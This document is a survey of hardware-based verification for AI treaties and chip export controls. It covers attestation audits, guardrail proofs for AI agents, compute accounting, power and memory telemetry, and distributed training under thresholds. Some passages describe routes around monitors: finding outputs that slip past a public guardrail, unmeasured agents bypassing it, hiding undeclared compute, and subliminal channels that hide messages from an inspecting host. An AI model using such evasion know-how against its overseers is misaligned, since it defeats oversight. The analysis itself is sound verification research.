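WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. To offer AI features such as chat summaries, Meta built a service that processes messages inside TEEs, using AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential GPU mode. The users' position is unusually close to an inspector's because Meta wrote the software, runs the servers and is the party the design has to keep out. The security company Trail of Bits audited the service before its launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

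Two of the problems were unmeasured inputs. The system loaded some configuration settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to make it run extra code. It also accepted the host's description of the available hardware without measuring it, so a malicious host could have described fake devices and gained them access to protected memory. In both cases, users would have received a valid report with the expected hash. Meta now restricts the settings to safe values, and its startup code verifies the hardware description so that tampering changes the measurement.

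Another problem was that the WhatsApp app checked whether AMD's firmware was up to date by reading the version number in the attestation report, which compromised firmware could falsify. The app now takes the number from a certificate that AMD signs.

The original reports also contained no random number or timestamp from the user. An attacker who broke into one TEE once and copied its report and keys could have impersonated the service indefinitely. Meta responded by putting a random number from the user's TLS connection into each report. This stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but the attacker can still pass the number on to a genuine TEE and get a fresh one. Sardar later found seven methods open to this kind of relay, including Meta's. Trail of Bits had recommended deriving the value from the whole handshake and pointed to the same draft protocol that Sardar now favours.

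Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why in the audit report.

Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI, and that the flaws were in Meta's implementation, not in the idea of a TEE. The audit supports this view, because Meta could repair nearly all the serious flaws. But Meta wanted the flaws found, so it hired the auditors and changed its software when they reported. A prover that wanted to cheat would benefit from an unmeasured setting and could plausibly call it an oversight, since a well-funded company made the same mistake by accident.

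Cloud services have similar gaps. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes no signed reference values for the hardware descriptions its cloud supplies. On Microsoft's Azure, the TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and a virtual TPM inside that layer separately measures the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running program matches it.

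Linking a hash to readable source code requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same program. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress on this but has not fully achieved it. An inspector would also need reproducible builds, and would have to repeat the review whenever the developer updated its software, because any change to the code changes the hash.

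The problem is worse for training software. Depending on its inputs, the same program, with the same hash, can train a small model for an hour or a very large one for three months, on permitted or forbidden data. PAL\*M addresses this by hashing the data and settings as well as the code. The verifier must then check that the list of hashed inputs is complete, and the WhatsApp audit suggests that this takes specialists with full access to the system.

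### Proof that a guardrail ran

A measurement can also cover the right program and still give little evidence that the result is safe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web search. Developers often claim that a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent does or writes, protects their users, but someone chatting with the agent online cannot check this.

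Jin and colleagues place an open-source guardrail in a TEE, inside a wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail, and the developer then loads the agent, which stays private. For each answer the TEE signs a report containing the measurement and

$$d = H(x, r)$$

where $x$ is the user's request and $r$ is the response. The user can compare the measurement with the published guardrail code, and $d$ with the conversation.

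Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code ten times, the signed report 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification failed every time, as intended. Running in the TEE made the guardrail checks and responses 25–38% slower, and producing a report took another tenth of a second. The rented server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, mainly because the TEE needed more memory, but still only $0.192 an hour.

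The guardrails themselves were less reliable. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a test set, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. A user could therefore receive a harmful answer with a valid proof attached. A malicious developer can also look for answers that get past the guardrail, because its code is public. The agent is also unmeasured, so a flaw in the wrapper might let it bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text instructions, not executable code. They warn against presenting the result as "proof of safety".

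Their trust assumptions matter as much as the error rates. They rented Amazon's servers and trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere, and the program called it through an outside service, so the TEE measured the program but not the model.

An agreement that required developers to run a particular safety test would have the same weakness. Attestation could show that the test ran, but the value of a pass would depend on how good the test was. Publishing the test lets everyone see what the hash stands for, but also lets the developer train its model to pass. If the verifier keeps the test secret and runs it in a TEE, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the developer has to give unknown code access to its model, and will want a way to check that the code doesn't leak the weights.

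### Vouching for the building

Since TEE.fail, the industry has concentrated on the problem of identity, and *Physical integrity* gives an example of how bad that problem was. Its author could take the firmware that Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines, run it on a server in a basement, and get an attestation that looked as if it came from Google's data centre.

The usual fix is a second signature from whoever has custody of the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's version as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. The owner collects an identifier from each machine and signs it, and the verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation. Intel has started to release the tools, and in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* the company moderator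 Benny_Intel announced the first version of a program that extracts the identifiers.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar scheme that any organisation can use with Intel, AMD or Arm processors. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The scheme also works against an outsider with a stolen attestation key, because the chipmaker's certificates tie that key to the processor it came from, and a processor in the outsider's possession is not on the organisation's list.

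The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain projects, keeps a shared register that links processors to physical locations, so that verification does not rely only on the owner's word. Members approve additions by majority vote. Only the first level of assurance works so far, in which people inspect the hardware in person. The group plans to add a second level using the method from the research paper by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, which shares the group's name.

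| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's key for cloud providers | A cloud company registered with AMD | Covers only SEV-SNP | In AMD's specification |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX | First tools released |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Depends on that organisation's guards | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses from several organisations | Somebody has to check each processor | Witness visits only |

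All four are versions of Parno's repair, with a cloud company, an owner or a witness as the trusted person $p$. Each works only if the condition $\text{TrustedPerson}(p)$ holds. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its physical security.

These schemes are a sensible way to exclude servers in garages, but a prover that owns the building can sign for itself. The data-centre certificate that Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues proposed has the same weakness. The signed statement would be true, since the machines do belong to the prover, but it would only confirm the ownership that worried the verifier. A state could likewise have its national cloud company sign for every server in the country.

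The people who build these systems sometimes claim less for them than the marketing does. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, as calling the aim of removing the host from the trust boundary "a bad one". Glaze thinks the technology's real use is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. That does not help one state check another's training runs, because the state being inspected is the one that can compel the operator.

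Endorsements would be more useful if the verifier issued them. A treaty body could inspect a server, record its processor's identifier and sign the result with something like Sakurai's tool, so that it could recognise the machine later without another visit. The signature would be reliable on the day of the inspection, but after that the body would need cameras, seals or guards to show that nobody had opened the server. The Proof of Cloud Alliance plans continuous monitoring as a third level but has not deployed it.

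Another way to avoid trusting one operator is to have several run the same work. One honest operator is then enough to expose a false result, because its own result will differ. But each added operator is another party that could leak secrets. For AI, this approach favours rerunning parts of a training run on machines that rival parties control, as in the recomputation schemes, but the prover would have to let its data leave its premises.

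### Locating a chip by signal delay

Governments that restrict chip exports have a narrower question: is a processor still in the country where the exporter said it would be? Signal delay can partly answer this without relying on the owner's word. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures the time $T$ until the reply arrives. If signing takes at least $t_{\min}$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the distance to the chip is at most

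$$d \le \frac{v\,(T - t_{\min})}{2}$$

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 kilometres, because the operator might have a faster radio link.

If a server in Frankfurt gets a reply with 20 milliseconds of travel time, the chip is within 3,000 kilometres and cannot be in China. A server in Taipei could not rule out China even if the travel time were only two milliseconds, because the mainland is less than 200 kilometres away. The verifier therefore needs trusted servers close to the chips, especially near borders.

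The result is only an upper limit on the distance. A congested network or a slow chip can only make the distance look greater, so ordinary faults cause false alarms but do not hide a smuggled chip. Parno considered the idea for TPMs, but an average TPM took long enough to sign that light could circle the earth about four times. He rejected the idea because signing took half a second or more and the time varied widely.

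*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) found that the timing of newer hardware was still too irregular for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. Those protocols check whether a device is within, say, 30 centimetres. Checking which country a chip is in allows errors thousands of times larger, so this objection is much weaker for export controls.

The same paper's more lasting objection is that distance does not identify a device when several could be within range. A signature narrows the candidates to whatever holds the key. As long as the key stays inside the chip, a delay check works well against a long-distance cuckoo attack, because forwarding the challenge to another continent takes too long. If somebody has extracted the key, the check locates the key rather than the chip. Location checks therefore still need tamper resistance. They also don't show what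 the chip is computing.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for such checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill in mid-November.

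The bill would accept inspections of facilities, "attestations" from companies (written assurances, unrelated to the cryptographic kind) or location signals from the chips, so it does not necessarily require signal-delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department would choose among these methods and that one would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

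Whether location signals count as feasible is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. According to Newsroom America, the private acknowledgement went further than any of Nvidia's public statements about its ability to track chips.

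Nvidia's assurance would help export enforcement, where the likely cheat is a smuggler or a dishonest reseller and the manufacturer can run the checks. The bill would do less for an agreement on AI training, because the committee's text covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad and would give other countries no information about the chips in American data centres.

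## Computation that is never declared

Suppose engineers fixed every fault described so far, so that no interposer could read a chip's memory, nobody could extract a key, and every report came from the machine it named and covered everything that machine loaded. A prover could still break a limit on training, without forging anything, by running the forbidden job and not reporting it.

### What a true report leaves open

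Attestation reports cannot establish completeness, however many of them a verifier collects, because each covers one program on one chip. A treaty limit needs a statement about every program $p$ and every chip $c$:

$$\forall p\, \forall c:\ \text{Ran}(p, c) \rightarrow \text{Allowed}(p)$$

Confidential computing does not supply that statement, because customers like the hospital never needed it. It even makes the statement harder to establish by isolating the virtual machines on a server from one another. Gloria Z points out that an operator could let an auditor verify one virtual machine and then start another on the same server, with a different model or without any monitoring. The first machine cannot detect the second. The product should work this way, since customers would not want a neighbour's virtual machine to report on theirs.

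The chip would therefore need a different function, not stronger locks. One option is a counter that records everything the chip computes and that the operator cannot reset. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Even a perfect counter would miss computation done on chips without one.

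### One per cent of a data centre

A small gap in the declarations can be enough. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the verified declarations cover 99% of that capacity, the rest amounts to

$$0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15} = 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}$$

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. The undeclared 1% would perform that many operations in $10^{7}$ seconds, or about 116 days.

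This figure is rough. An H100's peak speed is about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about half the theoretical peak, so the run would take nearly eight months. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need 12 days at peak speed, or a little over three weeks at half. To rule out a run of $10^{24}$ operations over a whole year, the verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the smaller data centre's peak capacity and 99.97% of the larger one's.

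*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists higher thresholds of $10^{25}$ operations in the EU's AI Act and $10^{26}$ in a Californian law. At $10^{17}$ operations a second, reaching these would take more than three years and nearly 32 years respectively. Accounting that is far too coarse for MIRI's treaty might therefore be good enough to enforce the Californian threshold in a data centre of this size.

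### What random checks can find

Suppose the prover hands over a log in which each record states that a server ran a certain model on certain data at a certain time. The verifier cannot rerun everything, so it picks records at random, as inspectors would pick chips. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false, the chance that $n$ independent checks find at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The length of the log hardly affects this chance, so 300 checks work as well on ten million records as on a hundred thousand. But if only 0.1% of the records are false, the chance falls to about 26%, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95%.

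The formula assumes that the prover commits to the log before knowing which records the verifier will pick, and that a false record always fails when the verifier reruns it. A transcript stitched together from different training runs would usually escape these checks, because only the joins are false. With one join among 10,000 segments, 300 checks would find it about 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer to run tests that need little computation on every segment, like those of Choi and colleagues.

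Sampling also cannot detect work that the prover never logged, however many records the verifier checks. If a prover truthfully logs 99% of its work and leaves out the rest, including the forbidden run, none of its records are false, so $f$ and the chance of detection are both zero.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting approaches the missing records from the other side. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation:

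$$\text{undeclared work} \le \text{total capacity} - \text{verified declared work}$$

Petrie and colleagues would have their guarantee processors issue receipts for every workload, which should add up to the data centre's full capacity. A verifier could then check the claim that no undeclared computation took place by subtracting the total on the receipts from that capacity.

A prover can now hide a secret run by overstating its legal work, so random checks are useful again. Rerunning a sample of the declared jobs catches records of work that never happened. But Baker and colleagues note that a prover could declare the same job several times, or submit a program padded with calculations that do not affect the result and then skip them. They think a verifier could look for duplicates but would find padding harder to detect.

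The subtraction is also imprecise, because it requires the verifier to know how much of their theoretical speed the chips reached. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may reach from less than 1% to about 90% of that speed, depending on the job and the software. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. The 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at $10^{25}$ operations for which the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$.

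One of the methods Baker and colleagues propose is to count the hours for which chips were active and assume that the operator ran them efficiently:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator manages 49%, then 2% of the chip-hours are unexplained, twice the share in Gloria Z's example. If the verifier instead assumes 49%, an operator that achieves 50% can hide 2% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. This would reduce false alarms, but the verifier still would not know the best achievable efficiency.

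The 2025 version of Scher and Thiergart's report rated compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year. In June 2026 Gloria Z still listed completeness among the problems with "no settled design", and thought even accounting for a known data centre looked difficult. Gloria Z's view seems more accurate for a limit as low as $10^{24}$, where errors of one or two percentage points matter.

### Measuring the power supply

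A power meter outside the chip gives the verifier evidence that does not depend on the chip's software. Ansari considers today's power monitoring good enough to detect large amounts of computing, but not to distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation.

A hostile operator makes it difficult to estimate the number of operations from electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) formalizes the problem. The verifier assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm by itself. The prover controls nearly everything else, including the number formats, the values in the calculation, the clock speeds and what the machine does when idle, all of which can affect how much power a given amount of computation uses. The relationship between power and computation varies even without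 a hostile operator. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Verifiers may do better by checking what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, using a coil that senses it from outside the cable. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and inference) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. The verifier does not need to have seen any of these disguises beforehand.

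This is an important advance because Ansari had reported in April 2026 that, although software could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power use and other measurements, nobody had systematically tested such software against deliberate evasion. Kimpson's method still depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When he left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time. That error is obvious and easy to correct, but if an operator slipped some training into the recordings, the monitor might come to accept it. The method is also better suited to enforcing a ban on all training on certain chips than a cap on the size of training runs, because under a cap, permitted and forbidden runs may draw current in much the same way.

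Measuring the current into every GPU would take many sensors. A meter for the whole building is cheaper, but it combines the power draw of thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whole-building metering when the operator tries to conceal its training. It uses simulated power readings because no real ones were available, and it notes that other loads can imitate training.

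### Filling up the memory

Another way to limit secret work is to occupy the memory it would need. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested a method for cases where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU. The verifier first loads a large block of random data into the GPU's own memory. At unpredictable moments it sends fresh random numbers, and the GPU has to return a hash that depends on those numbers and on data scattered throughout the block. If the operator has moved the block to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower connection. For a block of size $S$ and a connection with bandwidth $B$, the extra delay is roughly

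$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B}$$

On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU, it pushed part of the block out of memory and the replies slowed down.

The test's block takes up three quarters of the H100's 80 gigabytes, and an honest operator can't use that memory either. The test therefore suits chips that are supposed to be idle or running something small. Gloria Z suggests a version that checks whether the weights of the declared model are in memory. This wastes no memory, but a small declared model would leave room for a secret one.

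Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators rather than proofs, and they have not worked out the rates of false alarms and missed violations. The measurements can show when a different model of GPU has answered a challenge, but not when an identical GPU has. The researchers accept this gap, but it matters for compute accounting, because a prover could use a spare H100 to answer for another that is busy with a forbidden run. The verifier could challenge all the registered GPUs at once so that none could answer for another, but this would not stop an unregistered GPU from helping.

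### Finding the chips

All these methods start from a list of chips. Scher and Thiergart would build the list by tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a data centre may be easy to disguise. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips would go on the list at the factory, as in Shavit's scheme. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

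Chips already in use are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. If 0.1% of those were missing from the register, a prover could have about 4,000 chips that no meter or memory test would cover.

Cloud companies could help with chips that they rent out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of their billing and usage records to calculate each customer's total:

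$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

A customer that used 1,000 chips for 30 days, each at 40% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, would perform about $10^{24}$ operations. Cloud companies would need to pool their records, because otherwise a customer could stay below the limit at each of several companies. The audits also assume that the cloud company is not helping to hide the run, so they are of little use when the company is the prover.

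| Proposal | What it could limit | Main assumption | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips outside declared data centres | Nobody diverts chips before registration, and owners report old ones | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips at the sites visited | Inspectors can reach the right buildings | Usable now |
| Cloud audits | Secret work by customers | The cloud company is honest and shares its records | Companies already keep most of the records |
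| Power telemetry | Undeclared work in known data centres | Nobody tampers with the meter, and the declared work really ran | Coarse monitoring usable now, detection of hidden training experimental |
| Memory challenges | Large secret models on known GPUs | No identical GPU answers instead | Laboratory tests |
| Recomputation | Overstated declarations | The verifier gets the data and has suitable trusted hardware | Needs research |

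The network taps proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would add another check, but only at sites the verifier knows about.

### Training spread across small sites

Verifiers have hoped that a large training run needs a large building, which satellites and electricity companies can detect. Ordinary training supports this hope, because the chips must exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that sites exchanging updates this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second could train only a rather small model of about 600 million parameters.

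Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes. Rahman simulated a developer using these methods to evade MIRI's draft treaty, which would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer kept every site at or below that limit and connected them over ordinary internet lines.

| Training operations | Sites | Chips at each site | Cost of hardware |
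|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million |
| $10^{25}$ | 34 | 16 GH200s | $31 million |
| $10^{26}$ | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion |

Each run takes about two years. Rahman argues that a developer might wait that long if a treaty had slowed everyone else down. Finishing the smallest run in six months would take roughly four times as much hardware, which is still cheap for a company or a state.

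The results become less certain as the runs get bigger. The largest real run with these methods that Rahman found trained a model called Covenant-72B and used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about half of MIRI's limit. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, so applying them to a run across thousands of sites is a long extrapolation. Rahman estimates that a run of $10^{26}$ operations would produce a model only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about a fifth as much computation. A run of $10^{24}$ operations on two sites is much closer to what people have already done.

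Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* replies that a few large companies own most of the chips, so governments can watch their purchases, and that each data centre would still be too big to hide. The argument about purchases is good for runs that need thousands of chips, but Rahman's sites would be easier to hide, since 16 chips fit in a couple of servers. Large companies also don't own all GPUs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that Folding@home, a volunteer science project, gathered 280,000 GPUs at its peak, though it warns that AI training is a very different kind of work.

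Rahman does not think monitoring internet traffic would help, because the sites need less bandwidth than a typical American household has and could disguise their traffic patterns. Cutting connection speeds from 100 megabits a second to 10 would raise the hardware cost of a run of $10^{25}$ operations from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but a government could not impose such a limit on hidden sites without imposing it on everybody. Scher and Thiergart avoid this problem by proposing to restrict the connections of registered clusters, leaving enough bandwidth for a chatbot's replies but not for training updates. Their proposal works only where inspectors can check the cables.

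Rahman recommends combining a chip register with rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and a second registration threshold based on memory. The present threshold counts only computing speed, so an evader can fit a larger model at each site by using older, slower chips with a lot of memory. Adding the memory threshold would raise the cost of a run of $10^{25}$ operations by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would also need more staff, any of whom might report the evasion.

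These measures work best against the large runs, where the simulation is least certain. Two sites with 16 H100s each would also comply with the memory threshold, and a handful of people could run them. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups but not against states, and the register and inspections as moderately effective against states. Inspectors who found one small site would have trouble proving what it was for. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that the owner of a site below the threshold could deny doing anything prohibited, even though the draft treaty already forbade distributed training. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these sites, but MIRI set it high enough that ordinary people would never break the rules.

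## Who vouches for the chip

A verifier that has found every chip still has to decide whether to believe the chips' reports. The certificates behind an attestation end with a signature from the chip's maker, so the verifier has to trust that company and any government that can give it orders.

### The maker's signature

Commercial customers have little reason to worry about this. The hospital that rents a server runs its software on an Intel or AMD processor whether or not it asks for an attestation, so a malicious chipmaker could harm the hospital either way. The chipmaker would gain little from one hospital's records and could lose much of its business if caught taking them.

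Rival states have more reason to distrust a chipmaker's certificates. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American. If China wanted to check a training run in the United States, it would depend on certificates from companies that have to obey American law, and the American government might be the party trying to deceive it. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

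The deception would be easy. Simplified, the verifier accepts a report $R$ if

$$V(K_{\text{maker}}, K_{\text{server}}) \wedge V(K_{\text{server}}, K_{\text{att}}) \wedge V(K_{\text{att}}, R)$$

Here $V(K, x)$ means that $x$ carries a valid signature from key $K$, and $K_{\text{att}}$ is the attestation key. All three conditions concern only signatures, so someone with the maker's certifying key could generate a server key on a laptop, certify it, and sign reports for a machine that never existed. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of a TEE to accept, because anyone able to certify a key can produce valid reports containing any measurements.

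This forgery would not require anyone to open a server or buy an interposer. One order could cover a whole data centre, and the company that issued the bad keys would also be responsible for revoking them. No chipmaker is publicly known to have certified a chip that doesn't exist, and one that did would risk its reputation everywhere. But the forgery might need only a few employees with access to the key, and their government could order them to keep quiet.

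A treaty body could exclude imaginary chips by accepting reports only from chips it had inspected and listed. But the maker could still fake reports from listed chips if it had generated their secret keys and kept copies. One possible remedy is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny random differences from manufacturing, so the maker does not have to supply a key. However, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mentions serious unresolved questions about the security of keys on chips, including keys of this kind.

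Gloria Z also suggests involving more keys, so that several parties would have to collude. Spreading trust across parties is easy with hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines the American SHA family with the Russian GOST family, partly because of political concerns about whose cryptography to trust. Each country can run both functions on its own computers. Spreading trust is much harder with an AI chip, which normally has one designer and one factory.

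### China's questions about the H20

The prover has the opposite worry, that foreign hardware will spy on it or stop working on command. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

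Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not, because hackers could exploit them.

The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, and China may also have wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. Still, Nvidia could offer little except its word. Congressman Bill Foster later said that Nvidia had privately called location tracking feasible. This is consistent with Nvidia's denial, since tracking could be feasible without Nvidia having added it. But a Chinese buyer would have had no good way to confirm that the chips it had already bought lacked it.

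Verification equipment would make this fear worse. The H20 was an ordinary commercial product, whereas a verifier's device would be installed in the prover's data centre to report on it to a rival.

### Sensors on the other side's soil

During the Cold War, arms-control engineers had to address both fears in a single device. Under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, each side would have placed sensors on the other's territory. The monitoring country needed to know that the host had not altered the data, and the host needed to read every message to be sure the sensor sent only what both sides had agreed on.

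Cryptography seemed to satisfy both. The sensor would encrypt its messages with a secret key, and the host would hold a different key that let it read each message before forwarding it but not forge one.

Gustavus Simmons, who worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found a flaw. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that the sensor might secretly have two encryption keys whose outputs both decrypt to the same innocent message. The host would decrypt the message, find what it expected and pass it on. The sensor's owner could then read one extra bit from which key the sensor had used, through what Simmons called a subliminal channel.

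Digital signatures can hide much more. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret number $u$ and publishes a prime $p$, a base $w$ and the key $k = w^u \bmod p$. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$ and calculates

$$x = w^r \bmod p, \qquad m \equiv ux + ry \pmod{p-1}$$

solving the second equation for $y$. The signature is the pair $(x, y)$, and anyone can check it by confirming that $k^x x^y \equiv w^m \pmod p$.

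Now suppose the sensor replaces the random $r$ with a hidden message $m^*$. The signature still passes the check. Anyone who knows $u$, as the sensor's builder would, can recover the hidden message:

$$m^* \equiv y^{-1}(m - ux) \pmod{p-1}$$

The numbers $m^*$ and $y$ must share no factor with $p-1$, which the sensor can arrange. The host doesn't know $u$, and if the sensor scrambles $m^*$ first, the result looks like the random number that belongs there. The hidden message can be about as long as the visible one.

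*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces their discovery to a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so even a very small subliminal channel could have revealed to the Soviets which silos to target.

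According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), experts had already approved the plan when Simmons saw it, the National Security Agency thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice, and cost kept the United States from ever using the system. This account relies on Simmons's recollections, and one reader doubted its details about the missiles.

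Prevention was possible, at least for the digital part of the signal. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed an active warden, a device that alters each message as well as reading it. When the sensor sends a number $X$ that might conceal something, the host's warden multiplies it by a random number $X'$ of its own and forwards only

$$\alpha = X \cdot X' \bmod n$$

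The result looks random whatever the sensor hid in $X$. The warden corrects the sensor's later answers to match, so the receiver can still confirm who sent the message. The sensor could break the protocol to send a single bit, but the host would notice. Hidden signals in the timing or shape of the electrical pulses would need a separate defence.

By 1988 Simmons thought the problem was solved. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he described chaining two or more authentication channels so that each participant "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". Nobody could forge data undetected unless all the participants colluded, and no data had to stay secret from any of them. But Simmons assumed that a suitable sensor system already existed and that cheats would attack only its data, and researchers have had far more trouble with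 the sensor than with authenticating the data.

### Thirty years of information barriers

A treaty might require countries to dismantle nuclear warheads in front of inspectors. The inspectors would want to confirm that each object was a real warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only a pass or a fail.

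Both the inspectors and the country being inspected have to trust the chip. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that hidden functions in a verification system's electronics could leak secrets to the inspectors or approve fake warheads. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that after almost thirty years of research no system had satisfied both sides. Most designers favored simple systems, but few built them, and one American prototype ran a version of Windows XP.

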